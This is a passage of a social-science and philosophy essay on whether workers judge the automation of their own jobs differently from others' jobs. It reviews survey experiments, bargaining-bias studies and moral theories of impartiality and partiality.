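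The workplace scenarios were not matched to participants' occupations either. Each person saw one of five at random, and those who had never done the task answered hypothetically. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who worried about a less fulfilling life wanted less automation, while those who trusted the AI or expected to save money wanted more. These reasons could apply to other people's work as well as one's own, and the researchers did not ask anyone what AI should do in a stranger's job.

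### A robot or a new colleague

*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports the clearest experimental difference between how people view the loss of their own job and the loss of other people's. People preferred that other workers be replaced by humans rather than robots but, unexpectedly, preferred a robot when they imagined losing their own job.

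In the basic experiment in Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019), participants read about a firm that wanted to cut costs and could replace its employees with new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned some to judge as observers and others to imagine being one of the employees. Random assignment makes differences in age, occupation or general attitude to robots unlikely to explain the result.

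Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67% of observers preferred a human replacement to a robot, but only 40% of people who imagined losing their own job did. In a follow-up study of how sad, angry or frustrated people felt, observers reacted worse to robot replacements, while people who imagined being replaced themselves reacted worse to human ones.

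*Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), a statement from the Technical University of Munich, describes 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America. The researchers attribute the weaker reaction to robots to self-worth. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing a job to a robot feels less like a judgment of their ability. In later studies, participants saw robots as less threatening to their identity. Participants also felt less threatened when their human replacements relied on technology such as AI. The same results appeared among people who had recently lost their jobs, which makes it less likely that the effects occur only when people imagine losing a job.

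Participants did, however, see being replaced by a robot as a greater threat to their economic future than being replaced by a person. A worker replaced by a younger colleague can look for the same job elsewhere, but if a machine can do the job, other employers may not need her either. On average, the threat to self-worth mattered more to them than this economic worry.

The experiment does not show that people would welcome the automation of their own work, because the firm replaced its employees in either case. Nobody could choose to keep the job. Some invented ratings, from 0 for terrible to 100 for fine, show why this matters:

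| | Worker stays | New employee takes over | Robot takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's job | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Own job | 100 | 10 | 20 |

A person with these ratings would choose a human to replace someone else (60 against 40) and a robot to replace herself (20 against 10), as in the experiment. Yet she rates a robot taking her own job at 20 and someone else's at 40. If the two jobs are otherwise alike, she has an own-work asymmetry.

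Now suppose she is tired of her job and rates the three outcomes for herself at 60, 10 and 50. She would make the same choices in the experiment, but she would be more willing to see a robot do her own job than someone else's. Granulo and colleagues' results fit both cases, so we cannot tell from them which is more common.

They do show that people's views on automation depend on the alternative. A call centre worker who expects her employer to move the work abroad may prefer being replaced by a chatbot to being replaced by a foreign worker, and so appear to support automation, but she may oppose the same chatbot if she otherwise expects to keep her job. Christoph Fuchs, one of the three researchers, suggests that employees' representatives may react less strongly to automation than to outsourcing, though his team did not test this.

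The experiments are also from 2019, when few people had used an AI that could write or hold a conversation. Writers and programmers may compare themselves with a language model more than the participants compared themselves with a robot. If so, losing a job to a language model could hurt their self-worth more.

### When the threatened job is one's own

If people judge automation partly by what it would do to them, news about their own kind of work should affect them more than news about someone else's. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested this with a survey experiment. Some participants read about how technology affects people with routine, repetitive jobs, others read about how it affects white-collar mental work, and a placebo group read neither.

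Heinrich and Witko expected both texts to raise support for regulating AI, especially among people whose own type of job was named. Because each type of worker can read about either type of job, the design allows the same calculation as the example of the nurses and accountants. On average, the texts had only modest effects, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected way.

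That difference could mean that only knowledgeable people recognise a threat when they read about one, or that the text reminded them of views they already had about AI. Either way, an effect in one group of participants is weaker evidence than an effect in the whole sample, and another experiment would need to replicate it.

Support for regulation is also an imperfect measure of opposition to automation. A lawyer might want rules that make AI companies pay for bad advice and still be happy for AI to draft her contracts. With only two types of job, "own work" is also very broad. A programmer and a hospital manager could both read the white-collar text as about their own work, although their jobs have little else in common.

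Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, examined how people react when other workers lose their jobs to machines. In the experiment, 2,977 US adults read a news-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workforce. The control group's version gave no cause, while the other participants' version said that machines would take over part of production. Some of those participants first learned how well the US government ranks for effectiveness. Comparing the groups separates reactions to automation from reactions to layoffs in general.

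Learning that machines were the cause made almost no difference to the policies people supported. Ladreit combined their answers into three scores, for help to workers, for taxes and rules on firms, and for tariffs and immigration limits. None moved by more than 0.034 standard deviations, although the experiment was large enough to detect a shift of about 0.13. Participants did not find the job losses any more unfair either.

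They did become slightly more accepting of automation. Ladreit asked them to choose between the statements that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, and that there should be limits on how many jobs firms can replace. In the control group, 35.7% chose the first. Reading about the machines raised this by 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Even after the increase to about 40%, most participants wanted limits on automation when the workers in the story were strangers.

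An earlier experiment by Wu, which Ladreit reviews, seems to conflict with this. In that experiment, reading about automation raised demand for restrictions on companies' use of new technology. But Wu's control group did not read about any layoffs, so participants may have been reacting to the job losses rather than to automation.

The article also made Ladreit's participants more pessimistic about technology's effect on American workers, but not about its effect on their own careers. Ladreit concludes that they demanded no new policies partly because they did not feel threatened. That is plausible, but testing it would have required making some participants expect to lose their own jobs to automation, which the experiment did not do.

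Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, varied what workers were told about their own risk from automation. They asked 4,284 US workers for the percent chance that automation would cost them their job, or stop them finding one, within ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then told some participants how high people in their own narrow occupation had put this risk in an earlier survey, and compared it with the participant's own answer. These participants learned that their risk might be higher or lower than they had thought. A control group received no information.

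Workers who received worse news than they expected wanted more redistribution. When the risk figure they saw was 50 to 100 percentage points above their own estimate, their preferred average tax rate rose by 4 points and the universal basic income they wanted more than doubled. Such large surprises were probably rare, because even food service and transport workers, among the most worried, put their own risk at just under one half on average. Workers who received bad news also said they were more likely to join a union to protect their jobs, but not more likely to retrain or change occupation.

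Golin and Rauh found that a threat to people's own jobs changes what they want from politics, but Ladreit did not find this for a threat to other people's jobs. The contrast suggests that self-interest matters, but the experiments differed in other ways. Golin and Rauh gave people a figure for the risk to their occupation, while Ladreit gave people a story about a factory. Golin and Rauh also had no group that learned about the risk to a different occupation, so a nurse who read that 60% of truck drivers' jobs were at risk might have wanted higher taxes as well.

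Results for people's own risk also vary. According to Ladreit, Zhang also told people their chances of losing their jobs to automation in a 2019 experiment, and found no change in their views on redistribution, trade or immigration. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a newer experiment on personal automation risk, was on a conference programme in April 2026 and also concerns economic anxiety and support for policies.

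None of these outcomes measures whether people support automating their own jobs. A bus driver who learns that his job is at risk may demand a basic income because he wants to stop automation, or because he would accept automation for enough money. Joining a union looks more like resistance, but unions also negotiate severance pay and retraining.

### How strong the evidence is

An own-work asymmetry is plausible but unproven. The studies each lack at least one part of the test, as the table shows:

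| Study | Did people judge their own work? | Did people judge others' work? | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friis and Riley | No | Yes | Whether to automate an occupation |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Yes | No | How much of a task AI should do |
| Ranjit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | What character the AI should have |
| *Beliefs about Bots* | Yes | Yes | How much machines could automate |
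| Granulo and colleagues | Yes, in imagination | Yes | Robot or human replacement |
| Heinrich and Witko | Yes, by broad type | Yes | Whether to regulate AI |
| Ladreit | No | Yes | Policies, and whether firms are justified |
| Golin and Rauh | Yes | No | Taxes, basic income and unions |

The experiments show that people can react differently when they imagine losing their own job, and that news about their own occupation can change the policies they want. They don't directly show that workers oppose automating their own work more than outsiders do. That inference is reasonable for whole occupations, because workers could lose their income and job-loss worry correlates with lower support for automation. It is much less safe for single tasks, because workers who keep their jobs gain the most when AI takes over something tedious. The same accountants could be less supportive than outsiders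 of automating accounting as a whole, but more supportive of automating invoice matching.

Measuring it would not require a much larger survey. Suppose that people rate occupations from 0 to 100 and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 30. With the usual 5% significance level, a survey in which *n* people rate their own occupation has an 80% chance of detecting an asymmetry of about

2.8 × 30 / √*n* points,

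if we treat the outsiders' averages as known. With the 25 or so people who may have drawn their own occupation in Friis and Riley's survey, this comes to 17 points, so the survey could have missed an asymmetry as large as the 15 points in the example of the nurses and accountants. If 60% of the 2,357 participants had jobs and each had also rated their own occupation, there would have been about 1,400 such ratings, enough to detect an asymmetry of just over 2 points.

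## Why would people judge their own work differently?

People might judge the automation of their own work differently because they stand to lose income, know the job well, value the work for more than the pay, or have a self-serving bias. There is some evidence for each explanation, though most of it comes from studies of other questions.

### Lost income

When AI does a job more cheaply, many people save a little and a few lose a lot. Suppose 2,000 households in a town each pay $300 a year to have their taxes done, and five accountants each earn $60,000 a year from this work. If AI does the work for $50 per household, each household saves $250 and each accountant loses $60,000. The households may then support the change while the accountants oppose it, even if they all agree on how well the AI works.

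If lost income is the only cause of the disagreement, full compensation should end it. The households save $500,000 and the accountants lose $300,000, so each household could pay $150 to replace the accountants' incomes and still be $100 better off. If the accountants still objected after being paid, they would need some other reason.

No one seems to have offered workers this deal in a survey, but Jacobs asked about something similar in his four-country survey. He asked workers whether they would quit their job for a guaranteed income of 60% of their current salary, keeping their benefits, then raised the offer in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 120%. A slight majority would quit for 80% of their salary or less, and about 75% would quit for 100% or less.

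Most workers, then, would give up their jobs for enough money, but that doesn't mean they would accept automation. A nurse might take the money but still want patients to have human nurses. People who quit can also look for other paid work, which would be harder to find if AI had taken over their whole occupation.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them required less income, by 2 to 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived threat. This fits an explanation based on income, since a salary that may soon stop is worth less than a guaranteed one. However, Jacobs points out that pessimistic people might both expect to be replaced and settle for less.

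### What work provides besides pay

One in five workers refused even 120% of their salary. The unusually educated Indian sample raises this figure, since 29% refused there, compared with 16–18% in the other three countries.

Jacobs explains such refusals with a simple model. The smallest guaranteed income for which a person would quit is

*T*\* = *M* + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)/*α*

Here *M* is the person's salary, *N*₁ is what the job gives them besides money, *N*₀ is what they would have without the job, and *α* is how much they value an extra unit of money. If someone earns $60,000 a year and would quit for no less than $72,000 a year, then, apart from the pay, they value having the job $12,000 a year more than not working. If they would quit for as little as $48,000, they value it $12,000 a year less. On this model, most workers would be glad to stop working if their income were safe, and only about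 a quarter would be worse off if they received their full salary without the job.

Jacobs also asked workers how important various aspects of work were to them, and sorted 6,224 of them by what they valued most:

| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit (% of salary) | Refused 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 90% | 23% |
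| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% |
| Community at work | 23% | 80% | 17% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 70% | 17% |

People who work for a sense of purpose required the most compensation. After adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics, and counting people who refused every offer, Jacobs found that purpose-driven workers required about 5 to 6 percentage points more of their salary than people who work mainly for pay, or roughly $3,000 a year on a $60,000 salary. The difference is modest, and 14% of those who cared most about pay also refused 120% of their salary, so stated motives explain only part of people's attachment to their jobs.

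Workers who valued status needed the least money, which seems odd if jobs provide status. Jacobs suggests they would use the money to look for more prestigious work. When he asked what people would do if they lost their job but received a basic income, 55% of this group said they would seek paid work or start a business, while 79% of those who valued pay most chose leisure or travel.

Expecting to earn more later probably doesn't explain why some workers refused 120%. If it did, young workers should have demanded the most, since they have the most pay rises ahead of them, but those aged 18–29 demanded the least. The method could still exaggerate attachment, because anyone who noticed that the offers kept rising had a reason to wait for the next one.

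Work also gives people a professional identity. In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about Sherlock, an AI system that recommends treatments and agrees with the decisions of renowned tumour boards 90% of the time. They then rated their fear that it would undermine physicians' status and expertise, their fear that it would reduce physicians' control over patient care, and their resistance to letting it change how they worked.

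Participants resisted Sherlock more if they had stronger fears about status (correlation 0.38) or about control and care (0.53). In a model that included both, only fears about control and care predicted resistance directly. Doctors may therefore mind losing control of their work more than losing prestige.

The students felt more threatened than the physicians and resisted more, averaging 3.58 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13. Experienced physicians may be more confident that they have skills AI cannot replace. But students also have more years of earnings to lose, so income could also explain the difference.

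The questionnaire does not isolate identity very well. One item on control and care was the fear that physicians would be "less able to treat their patients well", which is a reason to resist a medical system even for someone who doesn't care about being a doctor. One item on status was the fear that AI could replace some specialities, which would put doctors out of work. Sherlock only advised physicians, so the study measured resistance to augmentation. Full automation might threaten identity more, though Granulo and colleagues found that losing a job to a robot hurts self-worth less than losing it to another person.

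### What workers know about the job

Workers see parts of their job that outsiders miss, such as calming an anxious client or noticing that a colleague is struggling. They also know which parts are a waste of time. This knowledge could make them less willing than outsiders to automate some tasks and more willing to automate others. Fear for their income would make them less willing in every case where losing the task might mean losing the job.

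The 202 workers in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* also rated how pointless each of their tasks felt, using five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". One statement was that nothing important would change if they stopped doing the task. When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' wish for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers can see large differences within a single job. One nurse found interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but recording vital signs less so.

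Outsiders might not guess which tasks workers would gladly give up. Processing loan applications and drafting and reviewing legal documents scored high on pointlessness, though clients might consider these tasks the core of a loan officer's or lawyer's job. But the researchers note that a task can feel pointless and still matter, for instance for compliance. A client who has lost money over a missing clause knows why someone has to check contracts, even if the lawyer finds it dull.

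Workers also thought that pointless tasks needed less human involvement. The researchers conclude that the tasks workers want to hand over are also good candidates for AI. That may be right, but self-serving bias could produce the same pattern. Workers may persuade themselves that the tasks they enjoy need a human and the ones they hate don't. To tell whether these judgments reflect knowledge or bias, the researchers would have had to compare them with how well AI performs the tasks.

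Outsiders may also be wrong about what automation would take away. Using the same workers and tasks, Ranjit and colleagues found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with happiness and autonomy, and less exposed tasks with relationships and emotional awareness. A customer who thinks AI will free a designer from tedious work may therefore support automating the part of the job the designer likes best.

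Ranjit and colleagues extended the workers' ratings to 10,131 tasks using simulated answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the simulated ratings, exposed tasks required more creativity than less exposed ones, but the workers' own ratings did not confirm this. The other six differences between the two groups appeared in both sets of ratings.

### Self-serving bias

People can also disagree in their own favour when they have the same information. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff received $30,560,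 the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The students did not know this amount.

Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and said what settlement they considered fair. Students who guessed accurately earned money or points towards their grade, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Even so, in the 26 pairs that received no help in countering bias, plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than defendants, a gap of about 70% of the actual award. Only 65% of these pairs settled.

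The bias was costly for both sides. Across the whole experiment, the guesses of pairs that settled were $6,562 apart on average, while those of pairs that did not settle were $41,800 apart. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reported a similar result in simulated bargaining, where negotiators with more biased ideas of a fair outcome went through longer strikes.

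An older experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, suggests how people can be biased about fairness without noticing. Participants learned that someone who had worked 7 hours received $25, and said what someone who had worked 10 hours should get. Their answers averaged $35.24 if they had worked the 10 hours themselves, but $30.29 if the other person had. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71, and equal pay would be $25. Both rules are defensible, and people gave more weight to the one that favoured them.

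People can also choose which standard to use when they judge automation. An accountant deciding whether AI should do accounting can judge it by its average accuracy, its worst mistakes or how well it explains itself to clients. If she holds AI to the strictest standard for accounting and a looser one for nursing, she may believe she has been fair to both.

To find out how the bias arises, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) told some participants which side they were on before they read the case file and told others afterwards. Those who knew beforehand settled less often. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, so the difference must come from how they read the file. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias results from selective evaluation of information.

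The 1995 experiment probably overstated how often bias prevents a settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who knew their role before reading the case materials settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis of the evidence favoured a model with no effect. They still consider the replication successful, because the results pointed in the same direction and biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the effect.

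There is better evidence that taking a side changes what people believe. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as judge in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Within about 40 minutes, more than half of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those arguing for the defendant. The judges fell in between. All three groups were predicting the outcome of the same case, so at least one must have misjudged the government's chances.

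These students had no financial stake in the case, so their bias may not be self-serving. Spamann prefers to call it "role-induced", partly because earlier research found that it persists after people give up the role. If he is right, an accountant who has spent years telling clients why they need her may still believe it after she retires on a full pension. Comparing working accountants with retired ones would help test this, since both groups know the job but only one still depends on it for a salary.

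Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found biased judgments of fairness too. Of these studies, it is the closest to a dispute about people's own jobs. However, negotiators may say things they don't believe for tactical reasons, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to the union or the school board.

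No one appears to have run this kind of experiment on automation. Researchers could write a file about an invented occupation, covering its tasks, its errors and the performance of an AI that might replace it. They would assign each participant to be a worker or a customer, either before or after reading the file. If workers who learned their role before reading gave the AI lower ratings for capability than workers who learned it afterwards, the difference would be evidence of bias. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) studied how information and personal stakes affect biased judgments of fairness, and an experiment on automation would need to vary both.

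### Leaders and front-line staff

People's position at work also seems to affect what they think of AI. On Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, 53% of comments about AI in 2026 were negative and 43% were positive, according to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026). But 67% of company leaders' comments were positive, Allwork.Space reports. Insurance claims adjusters were the most critical group, and 98% of their comments between June 2025 and May 2026 were negative, according to Claims Journal (2026).

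In *AI as Positional Tech*, Keum and Wang (2026) found a similar divide in a large set of employee reviews. Senior employees mentioned AI more often and more positively, and associated it with opportunities for the organisation, while junior employees associated it with their own vulnerability.

Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, argues that power explains the difference. Leaders can decide when to use AI, feel safe from being replaced by it, and are unlikely to face discipline if it makes a mistake in a memo. Accountants and customer service staff have to answer for errors in their work, even if their employer makes them use AI.

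Power may matter mainly because it changes how much people stand to lose and what they see of AI. When AI replaces an adjuster, she loses the salary that her employer saves. She also sees mistakes that her managers may not. One reviewer complained of spending 15–20 minutes at a time correcting AI errors because supervisors didn't check anything.

The reasons reviewers gave support more than one explanation. Merchant quotes Glassdoor's finding that 20% of criticisms concerned replacement by AI, the most common complaint, while 14% concerned pressure to use AI tools and 13% a company's focus on AI at the expense of its core business. Reviewers also seem to respond to how well their employer uses AI. The AIDE Institute, a research group that tracks how companies adopt AI, found that 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders promised more than they delivered, compared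 with 7.2% at companies that put execution first.

These figures provide little evidence about whether people judge their own work differently. People choose whether to write a review and whether to mention AI in it, so angry or enthusiastic employees may be overrepresented. Leaders may also have been thinking of other people's work. Most positive comments praised a company for benefiting from the AI boom or using AI well internally, and nobody asked directors whether AI should do their own jobs.

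### How to tell the explanations apart

The four explanations lead to different predictions about when the gap between insiders and outsiders would close:

| Explanation | Workers' full income is guaranteed | Outsiders get to know the job | Everyone reads the same file before learning their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Other benefits of work | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
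| Knowledge of the job | Gap remains | Gap closes | No gap |
| Self-serving bias | Gap may remain | Gap may remain | Gap shrinks |

The entries for bias in the first two columns are uncertain because researchers disagree about its cause. A guaranteed income should weaken the bias over time if people are biased because they want the money, but it may not if merely having a role is enough to bias them.

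Lost income is the best-supported explanation. Most of Jacobs's respondents would give up their job if they were paid their current salary or less, and Golin and Rauh found that bad news about workers' own jobs changed the policies they wanted. Money alone would not compensate a sizeable minority, who also value the other benefits of work. Neither finding shows directly that these motives lower workers' support for automation, but it would be surprising if they had no effect.

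The evidence on knowledge and bias is more indirect. Workers know things about their tasks that could justify a different view, but no one has shown that outsiders who learned the same things would agree with them. The bargaining experiments show that sincere people can misjudge evidence in their own favour, at least in legal disputes. It is a plausible guess that an accountant opposes automation because she needs her salary, but nobody has yet tested whether her salary has distorted her view of what AI can do.

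## When is it wrong to exempt one's own work?

An illustrator has AI translate her picture books into other languages. She thinks it right for publishers to replace translators with AI, but wrong for them to replace illustrators. A translator might accuse her of making an exception for herself. The accusation rests on three claims:

1. A moral judgement about automating one kind of work must also apply to any other work that is alike in the relevant respects.
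2. Translation and illustration are alike in those respects.
3. The illustrator exempts illustration only because it is her own work.

If all three are true, she has no justification for the exemption, but they don't show which of her judgements she should give up. She could accept AI illustration or start opposing AI translation.

The accusation of unfairly exempting one's own work concerns what a person thinks is right, not what she wants or expects. An illustrator who says only that she would like cheap translations and to keep her job has two compatible wishes. An own-work asymmetry in a survey doesn't show that anyone has made an unfair exception either. The accountants in the invented ratings had one, yet they still favoured automating accounting more than automating nursing.

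### Must the same rule apply to everyone?

The philosopher R. M. Hare built his moral theory on the first claim, which philosophers call *universalizability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), someone who judges that a person ought to act in a certain way must be willing to make the same judgement no matter which of the people involved she is.

In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare describes a power shortage in which the government has told people not to use electricity. One person could use some anyway and do no harm, because everyone else is going without. Hare asks whether he would permit others to do this while he obeyed the rule, and says he would not.

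Similarly, the illustrator can ask whether she would permit translators to use AI pictures while they campaigned against AI translation. If every occupation could exempt itself, AI would replace nobody and she would have to pay a translator, so she gains from her exemption only as long as most other people don't get one.

The test is easier to pass than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a racist can pass the weakest version if he sincerely thinks everyone should agree with him, including the people his views would harm. The illustrator would also pass if she sincerely believed that pictures matter more than words.

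A stricter version of universalizability requires that the illustrator would still make the same judgement in anyone else's place. She would probably fail, because if she were a translator she would be unlikely to accept a rule that protected only illustrators. But few moral judgements would pass. A ban on AI translation would also fail, since some readers can't afford human translations. Universalizability therefore shows that the illustrator needs a reason that others could use too, but not which reasons are good.

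### Giving extra weight to one's own life

"It is my work" may justify an exemption if everyone may give the same reason. Most people similarly think that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers'. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and held that a man who even considers sacrificing his wife for impersonal justice has made a moral error.

Williams also argued that impartial moral theories threaten people's integrity. Marshall (2025) takes his objection to be that these theories ignore the reasons people's commitments give them, not that they demand too much. On this reading, an illustrator who has devoted her life to drawing has a reason to defend it that other people lack. Someone who draws only for the money has a weaker reason of this kind.

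Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a more exact rule, which he later modified to meet an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan and others. In its original form, it lets people give their own interests extra weight, up to a limit. A person need not bring about the best outcome if

overall loss from choosing a worse outcome ≤ *M* × what the best outcome would cost her,

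where *M* is the same for everyone. Take an accountant who would lose $60,000 a year if AI did her work, and let *M* be 2. She may block the AI if the overall loss from blocking it is at most $120,000. That loss is what her clients would have saved minus the income she keeps, so she may block it if they would have saved up to $180,000. She may not block it if they would have saved $1 million. This treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which probably understates what the accountant loses. Scheffler does not say how large *M* should be.

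Kagan (1982) objects that most philosophers assume permissions like this one without defending them, and that feeling right is not enough to justify a permission. Scheffler's defence starts from the fact that people care about their projects from their own point of view, whatever those projects are worth to the world. This explains why a purely impartial morality feels alien, but Kagan could reply that morality may be demanding.

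Even if Scheffler is right, his rule is about what a person may do. It permits the illustrator to refuse to sell her drawings to an AI company, and a translator to refuse to sell his texts. It doesn't follow that she may favour illustrators when she helps to choose rules for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers allow partiality in everyday choices but not in choosing the rules that govern them. For example, a rule that lets everyone choose their own friends is impartial, even though people who follow it will favour their friends.

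Nagel (2009), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, observes that in politics people compete to put the state's power behind institutions that everyone will have to live under. This makes partiality harder to defend. A customer who pays extra for hand-drawn pictures has chosen to support illustrators, but a ban on AI pictures would make every customer support them.

Fair rules can leave room for people's attachment to their own lives. Cohen (1993), reviewing Nagel's *Equality and Partiality*, explains Nagel's standard for a legitimate political system. Nobody should be able to object that the system gives their interests too little weight or demands too much of them. Illustrators might reasonably reject a rule that made books a few cents cheaper by taking away their livelihoods without compensation. Nagel also thinks that governments must justify leaving things alone as fully as they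 justify interfering. A government therefore owes translators a justification if it lets publishers replace them, and owes readers one if it forbids this.

So whether the illustrator may speak for her own trade depends on what people have asked her. She may do so in a union meeting, or in a survey about what she wants. If she sits on a panel that is writing rules for all occupations, she may still tell the others what she would lose to automation, since they need to know. But when she recommends a rule, she should use only reasons she would accept from a translator. If survey respondents are asked only whether they "support" automating an occupation, they have to guess which of these roles they are in.

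### Is the work really alike?

Any two jobs differ in some way, so an illustrator who wants to exempt her own work from automation, but not a translator's, can easily find a difference between them. That difference justifies the exemption only if it bears on whether AI should do the work.

Care is often a difference of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that treating people with respect can require empathy and sensitivity to their needs. If so, comforting a dying patient differs from filing her records, even if AI would do both without mistakes. Outsiders see this difference too. Friis and Riley's participants found it far more repugnant to automate childcare workers than file clerks, and presumably very few of them had worked in childcare. So a childcare worker who exempts her own job may simply share the view of most people.

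The skill a job requires is a weaker reason to exempt it from automation. If the job should be exempt because AI does difficult work badly, the exemption should end when AI gets better at it. If the reason is instead that using a skill makes a person's life go better, translators can make the same argument as illustrators.

A job may need a human because clients want a person present, as they may at a funeral, or because they want someone who can answer for a mistake. The wish for presence supports exempting clergy more than radiologists, since a patient may never meet the radiologist who reads her scan. But a hospital may still need a person to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

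We can test such reasons by applying them to other cases. Some of the doctors in Susskind's example, who would readily automate law, may exempt medicine because patients have to trust their doctor. But clients have to trust their lawyer too. The doctors could say instead that medical errors kill people, but then they would have to exempt structural engineers as well. A sincere reason usually also counts against exempting part of the speaker's own job. A nurse who defends her work because patients need a human at the bedside should be willing to let AI do her paperwork.

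### Does a selfish motive make the belief false?

The translator may be right that the illustrator would see no difference between their jobs if she weren't an illustrator, but the jobs could still differ. An auditor's income may lead her to believe that companies need auditors, and she is still correct if they do. In Spamann's mock court case, the students who argued for the side with the better chance of winning were right to favour it, even if only because of the role they had drawn.

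Bias does reduce what we can learn from someone's opinion, and it makes claims in a person's own interest less informative than admissions against it. As an invented example, suppose we think it equally likely that accounting needs a human and that it doesn't, and there is a 95% chance that an accountant will say it does if that is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Hearing an accountant say that a human is needed should raise our confidence only from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or 51%. Hearing one say that no human is needed should raise our confidence in that from 50% to 10/(10 + 5), or 67%.

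If the accountant supports her opinion with evidence, such as tax returns in which AI missed a deduction, we can check that evidence whatever her motives are. Workers often have evidence that nobody else has, because they see the mistakes. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that anyone can fully take up the viewpoint of a person in a different social position. If she is right, outsiders who imagine doing the accountant's job still need her description of it. Outsiders may also be biased. Clients who would save money by using AI, for example, have a motive to believe that it does accounting well.

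We still have reason to distrust people's judgement of their own case. Hare thinks that ordinary people should mostly follow general principles, partly because self-interest leads them to deceive themselves when they reason case by case. General principles don't fully prevent this, because people can sincerely hold an impartial principle and apply it with a prejudice they don't notice. For example, two publishers might agree that AI should take over wherever quality doesn't suffer, and each conclude that quality would suffer only in his own department.

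If the illustrator unknowingly holds AI pictures to a stricter standard than AI translations, she has made a mistake in reasoning. She is morally at fault if she knows the standards differ and campaigns for the ban anyway, or if she avoids finding out because she suspects they do.

### Which preferences should count?

People who base decisions on public preferences have to decide which preferences to count. Utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible overall, and the simplest version of their theory counts every preference. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses several proposals to exclude some.

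The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal preferences*, about what one gets or does, from *external preferences*, about what others should get or do. His example is a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or out of contempt for black people, which is an external one.

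Dworkin would count only personal preferences. If other preferences count too, he argues, people's chances depend not only on what others need for themselves but also on how much others respect them or their way of life. Suppose a town can afford to keep either a human illustrator or a human translator, and each wants the post. Eight other residents use neither service, but six of them think art is nobler than translation and two think the opposite. If the town counts every preference, the illustrator wins by seven to three. If it counts only personal ones, the two are tied. Dworkin would say the translator lost the first count because her neighbours look down on her work.

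Dworkin called counting external preferences double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting, because it denies an equal say to the eight residents who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin has to prove, but still excludes external preferences because they conflict with the equal concern for everyone that makes utilitarianism attractive.

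Another objection is that Dworkin excludes too much, because he would also ignore personal preferences that depend on external ones. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell give the example of two opera singers, one who performs for money and one who performs only because she enjoys pleasing an audience. They argue that the second singer's wish to perform should not count under Dworkin's theory. Similarly, he would have to count a nurse's wish to keep her job for the salary, but not a colleague's wish to keep hers because she cares about patients. Chang would count people's moral and altruistic reasons when those reasons shape their own lives, and exclude them only when people want to impose them on others, so both nurses' wishes would count.

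Applied to automation, the distinction gives some surprising results:

| What someone says | Type of preference |
|---|---|
| Translator: "I want to keep my job." | Personal |
| Reader: "I want cheaper books." | Personal |
| Patient: "I want a human nurse to look after me." | Personal |
| Illustrator: "Translators don't deserve protection, but artists do." | External |
| Shopper: "Cashiers should keep their jobs because they work hard." | External |
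| Translator: "Nobody should read novels translated by AI." | External |

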